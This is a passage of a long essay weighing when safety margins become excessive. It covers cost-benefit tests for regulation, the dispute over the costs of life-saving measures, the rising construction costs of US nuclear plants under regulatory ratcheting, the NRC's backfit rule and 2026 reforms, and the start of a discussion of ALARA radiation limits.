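# When safety margins are excessive: the case against unlimited protection

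## What a safety margin is and when it would be excessive

A safety margin is protection beyond what anyone expects to need, in case of error, variation or surprise. Engineers who expect a beam in a warehouse floor to carry ten tonnes might design it to carry fifteen, or 1.5 times the expected load. The owner will very likely never need the extra five tonnes of capacity, but pays for it because a tenant may stack more pallets than promised, the steel may be a little weaker than certified, and the calculation may contain a mistake.

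Organizations also keep safety margins, though they seldom call them that. A hospital ward that needs eight nurses on an ordinary night may roster ten, so that patients still get care if one nurse is ill and a difficult admission occupies another. Management researchers call staff, time, money or equipment beyond what current output requires organizational slack. Slack is broader than a safety margin, since a firm may keep spare cash for an acquisition as well as for a bad year.

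Nearly everyone accepts that safety margins should exist, but people in the United States have argued about their size for more than half a century. According to Econlib's entry on risk and safety, Congress has created or strengthened a series of agencies since the late 1950s to protect citizens from unsafe medicines, pollution and dangerous workplaces. Campaigners for a safer society point to the damage that industry does, while their opponents complain that government forbids things needlessly. The opponents' general claim is that a firm, a regulator or a whole society can take too many precautions, and that the excess precautions waste money, block things people would have benefited from, or cause harm themselves.

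### Production against protection

That claim conflicts with much of what safety researchers have concluded about organizations. The psychologist James Reason studied disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. His influential 1990 paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, describes managers dividing finite money, equipment, people and time between production and safety. These goals are compatible in the long run, since a plant destroyed in an accident produces nothing, but they conflict in the short run because time a crew spends on maintenance is not spent on output.

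Reason later drew the conflict as a diagram, with a line of balance between production and protection. An organization that strays too far towards production ends in catastrophe, and one that strays too far towards protection ends in bankruptcy. Work Safety Hub's *Beyond Ordinary Part 2* retells this by saying that nobody wants to run "the safest organisation that ever went out of business". Aviation regulators also teach that protection can be excessive. Uniting Aviation's *Safety Management Manual*, a handbook of the International Civil Aviation Organization, warns in a passage on the "management dilemma" that excessive spending on risk controls can make an activity unprofitable and so endanger the organization.

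Reason thought that organizations rarely end up there of their own accord. Spending on production has a fairly certain result, but spending on safety may show none for years because chance plays such a large part in accidents. A manager who speeds up a line sees the extra output that week, while one who trains a crew better sees nothing if all goes well. When bad news does arrive, managers can explain it away as an operator's carelessness. Work Safety Hub adds that production brings in the income and that most managers came up through it.

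Protections also tend to erode when nobody defends them. In his chapter *In Search of Safety*, from *The Human Contribution*, Reason described how an accident or a frightening near miss pushes an organization to improve its defences. After some quiet years, managers "forget to be afraid" and resources gradually return to production. He recommended that organizations aim for the greatest resistance to hazards they can reach while staying in business, which is much more than most would choose on their own.

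Reason was writing about organizations that collect the gains of production themselves. A regulator that sets a margin for other people's plants collects none of those gains and takes the blame for accidents, so the pressures on it could easily run the other way. Reason also observed that once accidents in an industry become very rare, their presence or absence reveals little about how well defended an organization is. A badly run plant can avoid accidents for a decade by luck, while a well-run plant can still have a serious one. A clean record therefore cannot show that a margin is the right size. The margin could be twice as large as necessary, or too thin but not yet tested.

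### The marginal test

Economists consider protection excessive once the next unit of it costs more than the harm it prevents. The cost of that unit is its marginal cost, and the harm it averts is its marginal benefit. Average costs and benefits are misleading here because people usually protect against the worst hazards first and milder ones later, so a programme can be well worth its cost overall even if its last step was not.

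To apply the rule to deaths, someone has to value them in money. Governments use the value of a statistical life, the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. It is not intended as the price of a particular person. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so that on average it will kill one of them. If each would pay $142 to eliminate that risk, together they would pay $14.2 million. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates the figure for prices and incomes; for 2012 it was $9.1 million.

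Suppose a county is considering crash barriers for three stretches of a mountain road (the numbers here are invented). The barrier on each stretch would cost $10 million over its life. The first stretch has the worst bends, the second has some gentler ones, and the third is nearly straight.

| Stretch | Cost | Expected deaths prevented | Value at $14.2 million each | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
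| Worst bends | $10 million | 3 | $42.6 million | +$32.6 million |
| Gentler bends | $10 million | 1 | $14.2 million | +$4.2 million |
| Nearly straight | $10 million | 0.5 | $7.1 million | −$2.9 million |

Under the test, the county should build only the first two stretches. The third costs $10 million, or $20 million per expected death prevented, and another county may still have unprotected hairpins where the same money would save three people. A county that looked only at the totals would build all three stretches, because together they cost $30 million and prevent deaths worth $63.9 million.

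The conclusion about the third stretch depends on an uncertain estimate, though. If the barrier there prevented 0.71 deaths instead of 0.5, it would pay for itself, and few engineers could rule that out. Safety margins exist to allow for this kind of uncertainty. The example also leaves out injuries, which barriers prevent too, and counting them might change the result.

Leaving out benefits can make almost any protection look excessive. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would end its long practice of calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. If an agency counts the cost of compliance but leaves out health, nearly every limit will fail a cost-benefit test. Agencies also disagree about how to value benefits. The US Consumer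 Product Safety Commission had doubled the value of a statistical life for children, but returned to one value for all ages in a Federal Register notice (2026). A crib standard that passed under the old value could fail under the new one, even if the crib and the danger were the same.

Economists have turned the rule into a formula for the best size of some margins, such as dikes and bank capital. The rule is least helpful for risks with no upper bound, because there is no agreed figure for the harm.

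### Waste, futility and harm

People use the word "excessive" for three different faults, and each calls for different evidence.

A useful measure can go too far, as with the third stretch of barrier. Pierce and Aguinis described this pattern in management research in *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect*. Something beneficial reaches a point beyond which more of it either brings no further benefit or does harm. To show that a margin is excessive in this way, a critic needs to know what the last unit added. Evidence that the measure works in general does not help, because both sides already accept that it does.

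Other measures provide no protection at any level. A checklist that nobody reads prevents no accidents, whether it has five items or fifty. The critic of such a measure has to show that removing it would not change the risk. The remedy is to abolish the measure, because a smaller version would still be useless.

The most serious fault a protection can have is to cause more harm elsewhere than it prevents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had added the zirconium as an extra safety feature. James Reason noted a less dramatic version of the problem, that many layers of defences make a plant opaque to the people who run it. Such measures may be cheap, so this kind of harm won't show up in a budget, and someone has to look for the new risk and compare it with the old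 one.

The best-known evidence that a reserve can pass its turning point comes from research on organizational slack, a subject theorists had argued about for decades. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, Nohria and Gulati (1997) wrote that critics thought spare resources weaken the incentive to innovate and fund wasteful research, while defenders thought nobody can try out a promising project without them. A year earlier, in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) had proposed that both sides were right, over different parts of the range. Using data on 264 departments of two multinational corporations, they described an inverted U, in which innovation rises with slack up to a point and then falls. They argued that slack allows more experiments but also makes managers less disciplined about stopping the bad ones.

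Later results are less consistent. Work on listed US companies between 1993 and 2011 found a similar relation between spare cash and research spending, and it held in recessions. But among more than 2,000 US manufacturers, those with more spare staff and equipment simply put more effort into innovation. The curve was harder to find for profits and sales growth. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* found curves for US firms, but their turning points mostly lay outside the range of slack that the firms held, so hardly any firm was past the peak. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese high-technology companies between 1997 and 2005, found an inverted version of the curve, in which firms with a middling amount of slack did worst.

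These studies measure innovation and profit, not accidents. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in them, because successful firms accumulate spare resources. Still, they are a reason to avoid the common mistake of concluding that someone has too much in reserve just because having too much must be possible. The point at which reserves become excessive seems to depend on the industry, the type of reserve and the result one cares about.

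### Blocked goods and missed dangers

Many protective measures sort cases into safe and dangerous, and they can err by blocking a harmless case (a false positive) or letting a harmful one through (a false negative). With a given sorting method, people can generally reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose a scanner checks a million parcels, ten of which contain bombs. On its normal setting it catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless parcels, about 10,000. On a stricter setting it catches all ten and wrongly stops 5 per cent, about 50,000. The extra margin therefore catches one more bomb and delays 40,000 more harmless parcels. If that bomb would have killed one person on average, and preventing a death is valued at about $14.2 million, the stricter setting is worth having as long as a wrongful stop costs people less than about $355.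 With the same scanner accuracy, the stricter setting is clearly worthwhile if the parcels contain birthday presents, but not if they contain donor organs, because delaying an organ does far more harm.

In practice, the two sides of that sum rarely get equal attention. If the tenth bomb kills someone, the victim can be identified, the family can sue, and an inquiry will identify the official who chose the normal setting. The 40,000 owners of delayed parcels each lose a little, and most never learn why. Often nobody can identify the people who lose out. When a rule stops a block of flats from being built, even the people who would have lived there don't know that they would have. Economists would call their homes a forgone benefit, a good that would have existed if a protective measure had not prevented or delayed it.

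Critics of regulation rely heavily on this asymmetry, and they have a point, but the people whom a margin saves are just as anonymous. A driver doesn't know that he would have died at a bend if the county hadn't put a barrier there. Whether a margin ends up too large or too small probably depends a good deal on who sets it, because people accountable for accidents mostly see the dangers that slipped through, while those accountable for output mostly see the delays.

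### What hundreds of life-saving measures cost

One way to take anonymous victims into account is to compare the cost per life saved of many protective measures. Morrall's *A Review of the Record* (1986) did this for 44 US health and safety rules, the ones for which he could find fairly complete figures. He hoped it would be only a first step.

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) used published analyses to compare the net cost per year of life saved for 587 ways to reduce the risk of premature death in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. On those medians, a dollar moved from toxin control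 to medicine would save nearly 150 times as many years of life.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi values one statistical life-year at $600,000 to $800,000, using a 3 per cent discount rate, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). The median medical measure costs far less than this per life-year saved. The median toxin control costs at least three and a half times as much, and more after adjusting for inflation since the 1990s.

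In a second study, Tengs and her Harvard colleague John Graham took 185 of these measures and asked what would happen if the country kept its spending constant but moved the money to where it saved the most lives. They calculated that this would save 60,200 more lives each year, or that the country could save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the difference in lives saved "statistical murder", and members of Congress and journalists repeated the phrase.

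Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, examined the sources of that number in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She reported that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that the EPA had never put 79 of them into force, in many cases because they cost too much. Thirty-one were bans on asbestos products. The agency never imposed ten of these bans, and a court struck down the rest. No agency had even proposed the most expensive entry in the longer list, control of chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life. Money that was not being spent on these rules could not be moved to vaccination.

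Tengs answered that her team had asked experts how far each measure was in use, and that some firms might have adopted controls without being ordered to. The team had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185 measures. By Heinzerling's subtraction, the team therefore treated at least 59 rules that never took effect as though someone were at least partly following them. Heinzerling found it hard to believe that companies would volunteer to spend millions of dollars for each year of life saved. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* (Heinzerling 2002), she complained that the team had still not disclosed which rates it assumed for which rules. Without those rates, no outsider can recompute the 60,200, and on this point Heinzerling's argument is much stronger. If anything, an agency's decision to reject a costly rule shows that the marginal test is working.

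She also found duplicates. Emission controls for arsenic at glass plants appear twice in the longer list, at $2.3 million per year of life according to one analyst and $51 million according to another. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appear five times in the shorter list. Tengs had used those plants as an example in a popular report for the NCPA, a think tank, where she put the cost at $2.8 million a year for at most one life saved per decade. The report's figures for seat belts on school buses cannot be right as printed. They are listed as costing $1.6 million a year and saving one child a year, but also as costing $2.8 million per year of life. Since saving a child saves many years of life, the cost per year of life should be far less than $1.6 million.

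Another objection is that the tables count only deaths, and for toxic substances usually only deaths from cancer, which are the easiest to quantify. They leave out damage to lungs, nerves and fertility, as well as damage to rivers and wildlife. Tengs replied that medical and injury-prevention measures also have uncounted benefits. That is true, but the omission probably understates the benefits of environmental rules more, because measures such as helmet laws don't protect rivers.

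Tengs and her colleagues discounted future years of life by 5 per cent for each year of delay, so a year of life 42 years away counted as about an eighth of a year. Cancers take decades to develop, so discounting makes rules that prevent them look less worthwhile. Tengs defended the practice by arguing that if lives saved later counted in full, a planner would always invest the money to save more people in future, and would never spend it. Heinzerling thought this fanciful, partly because nobody can go back and prevent pollution that has already happened. For deaths that a measure prevents straight away, discounting makes little difference to the comparison, because a higher rate raises both the cost per discounted year of life and the value of such a year (Viscusi's figure more than doubles at 10 per cent), and the two effects roughly cancel. They do not cancel for a cancer thirty years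 off, and the choice of rate can then decide whether a rule passes.

In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), Tengs described the second study as showing that the same money could save more lives if it moved from less to more cost-effective measures. She never claimed to have judged regulation itself, and she had told the Senate that neither paper was about the EPA. The breakdown of her results supports her account. More than half of the 60,200 extra lives came from wider use of cheap medical measures that already existed and about 5 per cent from toxin control, while moving the EPA's money around within the EPA accounted for less than 2 per cent.

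## American nuclear plants: how rules tightened and costs multiplied

The United States built most of its nuclear power plants between the late 1960s and the 1980s, while the cost of building one rose about fourfold after inflation. Critics of regulation regard this as the clearest case of safety rules pricing a useful technology out of the market. Others blame the companies for managing their projects badly, or think the early reactors were not safe enough. The argument is hard to settle because the rules, reactor sizes, wages and interest rates all changed at once.

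The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, including the cost of borrowing, plants begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $700 million for a large reactor of about a million kilowatts. Those begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100 per kilowatt. Three-quarters of the increase came from the extra labour, materials, equipment and land that went into each plant. The agency isolated this part by calculating the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if a utility could build it in a single night and so pay no interest.

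The utilities did not foresee most of this. The table compares the average overnight cost and construction time they expected when work began with the actual figures.

| Work began | Expected cost per kW (1982 dollars) | Actual cost per kW | Expected months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
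| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The last two rows include eight plants that were only about 90 per cent complete. By 1974 the utilities had seen earlier projects double and triple in cost, yet they still underestimated the cost of the next ones by a factor of almost four.

The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, compared what individual companies paid for their reactors in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990). He reported that Commonwealth Edison of Chicago paid $146 per kilowatt for its Dresden plants in 1970–71 and $1,880 for Byron and Braidwood in 1985–87. Northeast Utilities paid $153 for the first reactor at Millstone and $3,326 for the third, fifteen years later. Even after adjusting these figures for inflation, the two companies' costs rose roughly fivefold and eightfold. Cohen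 thought incompetence was a poor explanation, since the same companies had built reactors quickly and cheaply in the early 1970s.

### How one new requirement multiplies

Cohen blamed regulatory ratcheting, the tendency of regulators to add or tighten safety requirements and seldom remove them. The name comes from the ratchet wrench, which swings back and forth but only tightens the bolt.

Costs begin to rise when the regulator asks for something new, such as another backup system, which happened constantly in the 1970s. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors until 1975, and at its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote guides on how to design and build a plant. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) counts 36 new guides in 1973, or three a month, and 30 revised guides in 1978. Some of the new guides only explained existing rules, so the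 count slightly exaggerates the change.

If construction has not started, a new requirement adds roughly the price of the extra equipment, which can be substantial. Cohen cites an estimate that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41 per cent, the concrete by 27 per cent, the length of piping by 50 per cent and the electrical cable by 36 per cent.

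The same requirement costs far more on a half-built plant. Engineers have to find space for equipment in rooms whose walls are already standing, and crews have to move pipes and cables they have just installed and sometimes chip out hardened concrete. Cohen called this "regulatory turbulence". Some builders tried to anticipate future rules and paid for features that nobody ever required.

The turbulence also slowed work that had nothing to do with the new rule. On an ordinary building site, a supervisor who finds a pipe in the way of a valve moves the pipe a few inches. By Cohen's account, doing this on a nuclear site had become a serious violation. The supervisor had to refer the change to engineers at the home office, who ran it through their computer models of vibration and earthquakes while pipefitters and welders waited.

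Delay itself also costs money. A utility that has borrowed $2.5 billion at 15 per cent owes just over $1 million in interest for every day the plant stands idle, close to what Cohen says a day's delay typically cost. Interest adds the most to early spending. A dollar of engineers' pay, borrowed at 15 per cent twelve years before the plant opens, becomes more than $5 of debt by opening day. Builders would therefore spend heavily to save time. On Long Island, one crew machined a load of wrongly sized pipe on site because sending it back would have taken too long. A longer project is also more likely to face another new rule, as the Energy Information Administration pointed out, and that rule can cause further delay.

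Nothing pushes regulators to loosen the rules. Cohen complained that the NRC kept early requirements even after experience had shown them to be stricter than necessary. His claim that regulators never loosened anything is slightly overstated, because Benson found that NRC staff withdrew batches of guides in 1981, 1991 and 2010. But they often withdrew guides because a binding rule or an industry code now covered the same subject, and those withdrawals gave builders no relief.

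Opponents of a plant could also cause delay. Cohen blames them for three lost years at Shoreham on Long Island, where the hearings included days of reading newspaper articles aloud. Once the plant was finished, Suffolk County refused to take part in the evacuation exercises that the NRC required, and New York State eventually offered to buy the plant for $1 and dismantle it. Shoreham was unusual, though. A different Cohen, the economist Linda Cohen, studied the hearings on construction permits in 1979. According to Benson's summary, she found that procedural objections had no measurable effect on how long a permit took. Permits took eleven months longer when there were objections about accidents, which she attributed mainly to the NRC's own uncertainty about whether the reactors were safe.

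### How much of the rise regulation caused

Cohen calculated that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. In his calculation, the cost of labour and materials roughly doubled in real terms during the 1970s, and the lengthening of projects from seven years to twelve roughly doubled the final cost again.

Cohen attributes too much of the cost increase to regulation in both halves of his calculation. In the first, he treats all the extra labour and materials as the result of regulation, but his own table suggests there were other causes. In 1987, labour cost $1,520 per kilowatt at the typical nuclear plant under construction and $660 at the cheapest plants, which were regulated by the same NRC. Field supervision cost nearly five times as much at the typical plant. The second half depends on a multiplier for interest and rising prices, which rose from 1.45 for an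 eight-year project in 1973, when inflation was 4 per cent, to 3.2 for a twelve-year project in 1980, when inflation was 12 per cent. Part of that rise comes from the inflation Cohen says he has excluded.

Cohen argues that new rules did the most damage where they caught a plant at an awkward stage. That is plausible, but the builders had some control over this, because many started construction before finishing the design. Management also seems to have mattered a great deal. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities acting as their own construction managers built for about 35 per cent less than those that hired outside firms, and their costs fell with experience while the outside firms' did not. The agency also tried to measure the effect of regulation, but could not separate it statistically from the effect of the industry's experience, because rules and experience both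 accumulated year by year. Nor could it separate the cost of rule changes during construction from the cost of running a long project badly.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania offers something closer to an experiment. In March 1979 the core of a reactor there partly melted. The NRC stopped licensing plants until the following February and wrote hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to reactors already under construction. A 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactors finished before the accident with those that were under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build, as Nordhaus recounts in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. Overnight costs exclude interest, so borrowing during the delay cannot explain the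 difference.

That figure still overstates the accident's effect. Costs had already risen by 190 per cent across the 48 reactors that utilities began after 1967 and finished before the accident, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?*. Reactors still under construction in 1979 belonged to a later, more expensive generation, and slow, troubled projects were more likely than good ones to be unfinished by then. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was also under construction in 1979, but it took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, while costs for other plants under construction at the time of the accident reached nearly $11,000.

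Nordhaus thinks the earlier rise also had a regulatory cause. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Licensing stopped for well over a year while the commission rewrote its procedures. Reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25 per cent more. Nordhaus therefore describes two steps, in the early 1970s and the early 1980s, rather than the steady ratchet Cohen saw. Benson's records only partly fit this account, because reviews of construction permits had been getting longer since the late 1960s.

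Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, the sharpest critics of the 2016 paper, agree in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016) that Three Mile Island raised costs, partly through new requirements. They object to treating the accident as the industry's turning point, because 40 per cent of American cancellations came before it.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the rise in the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant between 1976 and 1987 among 61 headings. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes made up 72 per cent of the rise, although the reactor design had not changed. This fits Cohen's account of idle welders waiting for the home office, but it does not show that rules were to blame, since a badly organized site also needs more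 supervisors. The government database behind these figures lists many suspected causes, including proliferating rules, rework, inflexible quality checks, low morale and managers' preoccupation with inspectors, but does not show how much each contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much regulation added to the cost of one part of the plant, the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. This figure can't be applied to whole plants or to the 1970s. The containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total, and four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, mostly because Westinghouse's newer design had a much thicker steel shell. The figure may be too low even for the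 containment. Westinghouse adopted the thicker shell partly for safety, so that air could cool the reactor without help from operators, but Eash-Gates and colleagues count that change as research and development.

They attribute the remaining 40 per cent or so to work on site getting worse. Between 1976 and 1987 the amount of concrete that a nuclear worker placed in an hour fell by half, a much steeper decline than in the rest of the construction industry. Interviews suggested that skilled workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours. Missing materials and tools, which are hard to blame on the NRC, accounted for 27 per cent of the lost time in one survey of six plants.

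So there is no credible estimate of regulation's share of the cost increase for a whole plant. That share was probably large, and the changes made during construction were probably the most wasteful part of it. But the fourfold increase Cohen attributes to regulation is about as big as the entire real increase the Energy Information Administration measured. If he were right, mistakes by utilities and their contractors would explain almost none of the increase.

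### France, South Korea and China

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that the United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more gently in France and fell in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors. These differences suggest that the technology alone does not explain the American increase.

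Koomey and colleagues trust neither comparison. The French figures come from a state audit that left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and cut the interest bill. They put the programme's true total at €106 billion, not €73 billion. The South Korean figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited. They also say that costs rose in almost every country outside South Korea from the 1970s onwards. They seem to be right about the general direction, and Nordhaus himself says that each new class of French reactor cost more than the last. The latest, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. But even after a generous correction to the French accounts, there is a large difference between a gentle rise and a fourfold one.

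China's costs are harder to judge because independently verified figures are largely missing, as they are for Japan and South Korea. Builders in all three countries have finished reactors faster than the global median since 1990, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues, and slow projects tend to be expensive. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, concludes from the international comparison that rising costs come from particular institutions, rules and policies and are not inherent to building reactors. In the United States, costs rose even when utilities repeated a standard design. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four designs American utilities built most often.

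None of this evidence isolates the effect of regulation. South Korea and China also had state-backed builders and steady orders. Pielke regards rule changes during construction as the best-documented cause of American cost growth, and a country can avoid such changes without having weaker rules.

### What the extra safety bought

Many of the people who designed and built the plants told Cohen privately that the new requirements had not made them safer. More pipes mean more places for a break, and more wiring means more chances to connect something wrongly. The piece of zirconium that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor in 1966 had been added for safety. Cohen was more cautious, and wrote that it was hard to tell whether the individual improvements outweighed the added complexity.

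Benson looked for an answer in the reports that operators must send the NRC after events such as unplanned shutdowns or safety system failures. He compared 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020 and found that a 1 per cent longer review for the operating licence was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reported events. The average review took 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications made after it. He estimates that an increase of that size is associated with about 42 per cent fewer events.

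He does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Review lengths were not randomly assigned, and reactors that waited longer may have differed in ways he could not measure. The events are also rarely serious. He found no such link for the time spent on construction permits, for amendments to the safety reports, or for objections from state governments, although the amendments and objections were associated with longer waits for an operating licence.

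As he acknowledges, his method also cannot detect the benefit of a rule that applied to every reactor of a given period, such as the stricter standards for emergency cooling, because it compares those reactors with one another. Many of the most expensive requirements were of this kind. The typical reactor reported about 97 per cent fewer events in 2020 than in 1984, a far larger change than any he associates with licensing. The decline happened long after the plants were built, and much of it presumably came from operators learning to run them better.

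The energy analyst Charles Komanoff also defended the tightening. He attributed most of a sixfold rise in real costs to new reactors' greater complexity and scope and to closer regulatory surveillance. He argued that as the fleet grew, reactors had to become safer just to keep the total risk constant. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident each year. With ten reactors, the country can expect one such accident every thousand years, and with a hundred reactors, one every hundred years. To return to one every thousand years, each reactor has to become ten times safer.

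Komanoff's argument explains well why the public and the NRC kept asking for more, but it does not by itself justify the spending. A hundred reactors also produce ten times as much electricity as ten. Under the marginal test, making one reactor safer is worth the same however many others exist, unless an accident at one plant harms the rest. The accident at Three Mile Island plainly did, because utilities all over the country had to stop, redesign and rebuild. The more plants there are, the more an accident costs in this way. This strengthens Komanoff's argument, but it supports a tenfold improvement only if the harm to other plants is very large.

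Whether the rules were worth their cost depends heavily on the risk of an accident, as a rough calculation shows. If, purely for illustration, regulation caused a third of the difference between the cheapest and most expensive groups in the table above, it added about $570 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, or around $1.9 billion at today's prices for a large reactor. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the rules would have to save more than 130 lives per reactor to be worth it. But a severe accident also empties towns and destroys the plant. If one did $200 billion of damage in total, the rules would pay for themselves by cutting the chance of it by about 1 in 4,000 a year over forty years. The government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the total chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year. If that was right, no rule could have reduced the risk by that much. Four years later,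 after only a few hundred reactor-years of American operation, a core did partly melt. Long-term studies found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby. Critics take this as a sign that the plant was already safe enough, but the containment building also did its job, and it is itself an expensive safety margin.

Once nuclear plants had become so expensive, Cohen notes, burning coal was the cheaper way to generate electricity, and coal smoke kills people even when a plant runs normally. Where regulation led utilities to abandon unfinished nuclear plants and burn coal instead, the resulting deaths count as harm from the added safety margin. It is unclear how often this happened, because high interest rates and lower forecasts of electricity demand were also leading utilities to cancel plants.

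### The backfit rule and the 2026 reforms

The NRC does have a rule against needless additions. The backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, covers new or changed requirements for plants that already have a permit or licence. Before imposing one, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The second condition is close to the marginal test. The first also rules out changes that bring only a small benefit, even if they cost almost nothing. The NRC put the rule into roughly this form in 1985, when most of the reactors in the table were already running or nearly finished.

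Under the rule, the NRC needs no cost justification for a change that is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, that redefines adequate protection, or that brings a plant into line with existing rules. The Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not weigh costs in deciding what is adequate. The reasoning is that a plant must meet a minimum standard of safety whatever the expense. But neither the act nor the NRC has expressed that minimum as a number, so the NRC decides case by case which demands must pass a cost test. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, it invoked adequate protection when it ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power.

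The backfit rule also applies only to added requirements. A requirement from 1973 that no longer serves a purpose stays in force without any analysis until someone argues for removing it.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", set off a broad revision of the NRC's rules. The provision most relevant to Cohen's account requires the NRC to set stringent thresholds for design changes during construction. The NRC addressed this in a licensing proposal of July 2026, described in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. It would also let developers start work on parts of a plant that do not affect safety as soon as the NRC accepts their application for review. According to the NRC's announcement, the proposal would focus safety requirements on credible scenarios that contribute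 significantly to risk. A separate NRC proposal of April 2026 covers reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized.

Of all these changes, a high threshold for new requirements during construction has the best evidence behind it. It would leave the standard for new designs alone but make it harder to impose a new standard on a half-built plant, where the same protection costs the most. The danger is that someone discovers a real flaw after construction is underway. The exception for adequate protection would still cover a serious flaw, because it rests on an act of Congress, which an executive order cannot repeal. A future NRC could also stretch the exception to get around the threshold.

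In December 2025 the NRC also proposed conditional expiry dates for several regulations that it considers obsolete, in response to a different order, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025). Cohen had complained that there was no routine of this sort for removing rules. But it is hard to tell which rules are obsolete. One on the list requires designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. Eash-Gates and colleagues name the need to withstand such a crash as the main regulatory obstacle to using less concrete in the containment building, where they see some of the best chances to cut costs. Dropping the rule might therefore save a significant amount of money, but nobody can show from experience that the protection is unnecessary, because no airliner has ever hit a reactor.

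## Radiation limits: keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable

Nuclear plants, hospitals, universities and other users of radioactive material expose people to a little radiation even in normal operation. The United States caps the dose for workers and neighbours. Since the 1970s it has also required these organizations to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the cap, a duty known as ALARA. Critics consider this a safety margin with no natural end, and in July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to abolish the requirement.

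### A straight line down to zero

American regulators measure doses in rem. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem, or a hundredth of a rem, according to McDermott (2026), in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*. The annual limit is 5 rem for a worker and 100 millirem for a member of the public.

Radiation burns skin and damages organs only above a certain dose, so a limit below that dose prevents these injuries. Cancer is harder to regulate because higher doses make it more likely, but nobody has established a dose below which the risk disappears. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that no such dose exists. It extends the cancer risk observed at high doses, mainly among survivors of the atomic bombs, in a straight line down to zero dose, so that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk.

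In its 2026 proposal, the NRC puts the slope of that line at about five fatal cancers per 10,000 rem. A worker who received the full 5 rem in a year would therefore have a 1-in-400 chance of dying of cancer as a result. Forty such years would add roughly 10 percentage points to the 20% risk that Americans already face. ALARA is based on the reasoning that, if the model is right, an employer that complies with the limit is still doing some harm and could do less by reducing doses further.

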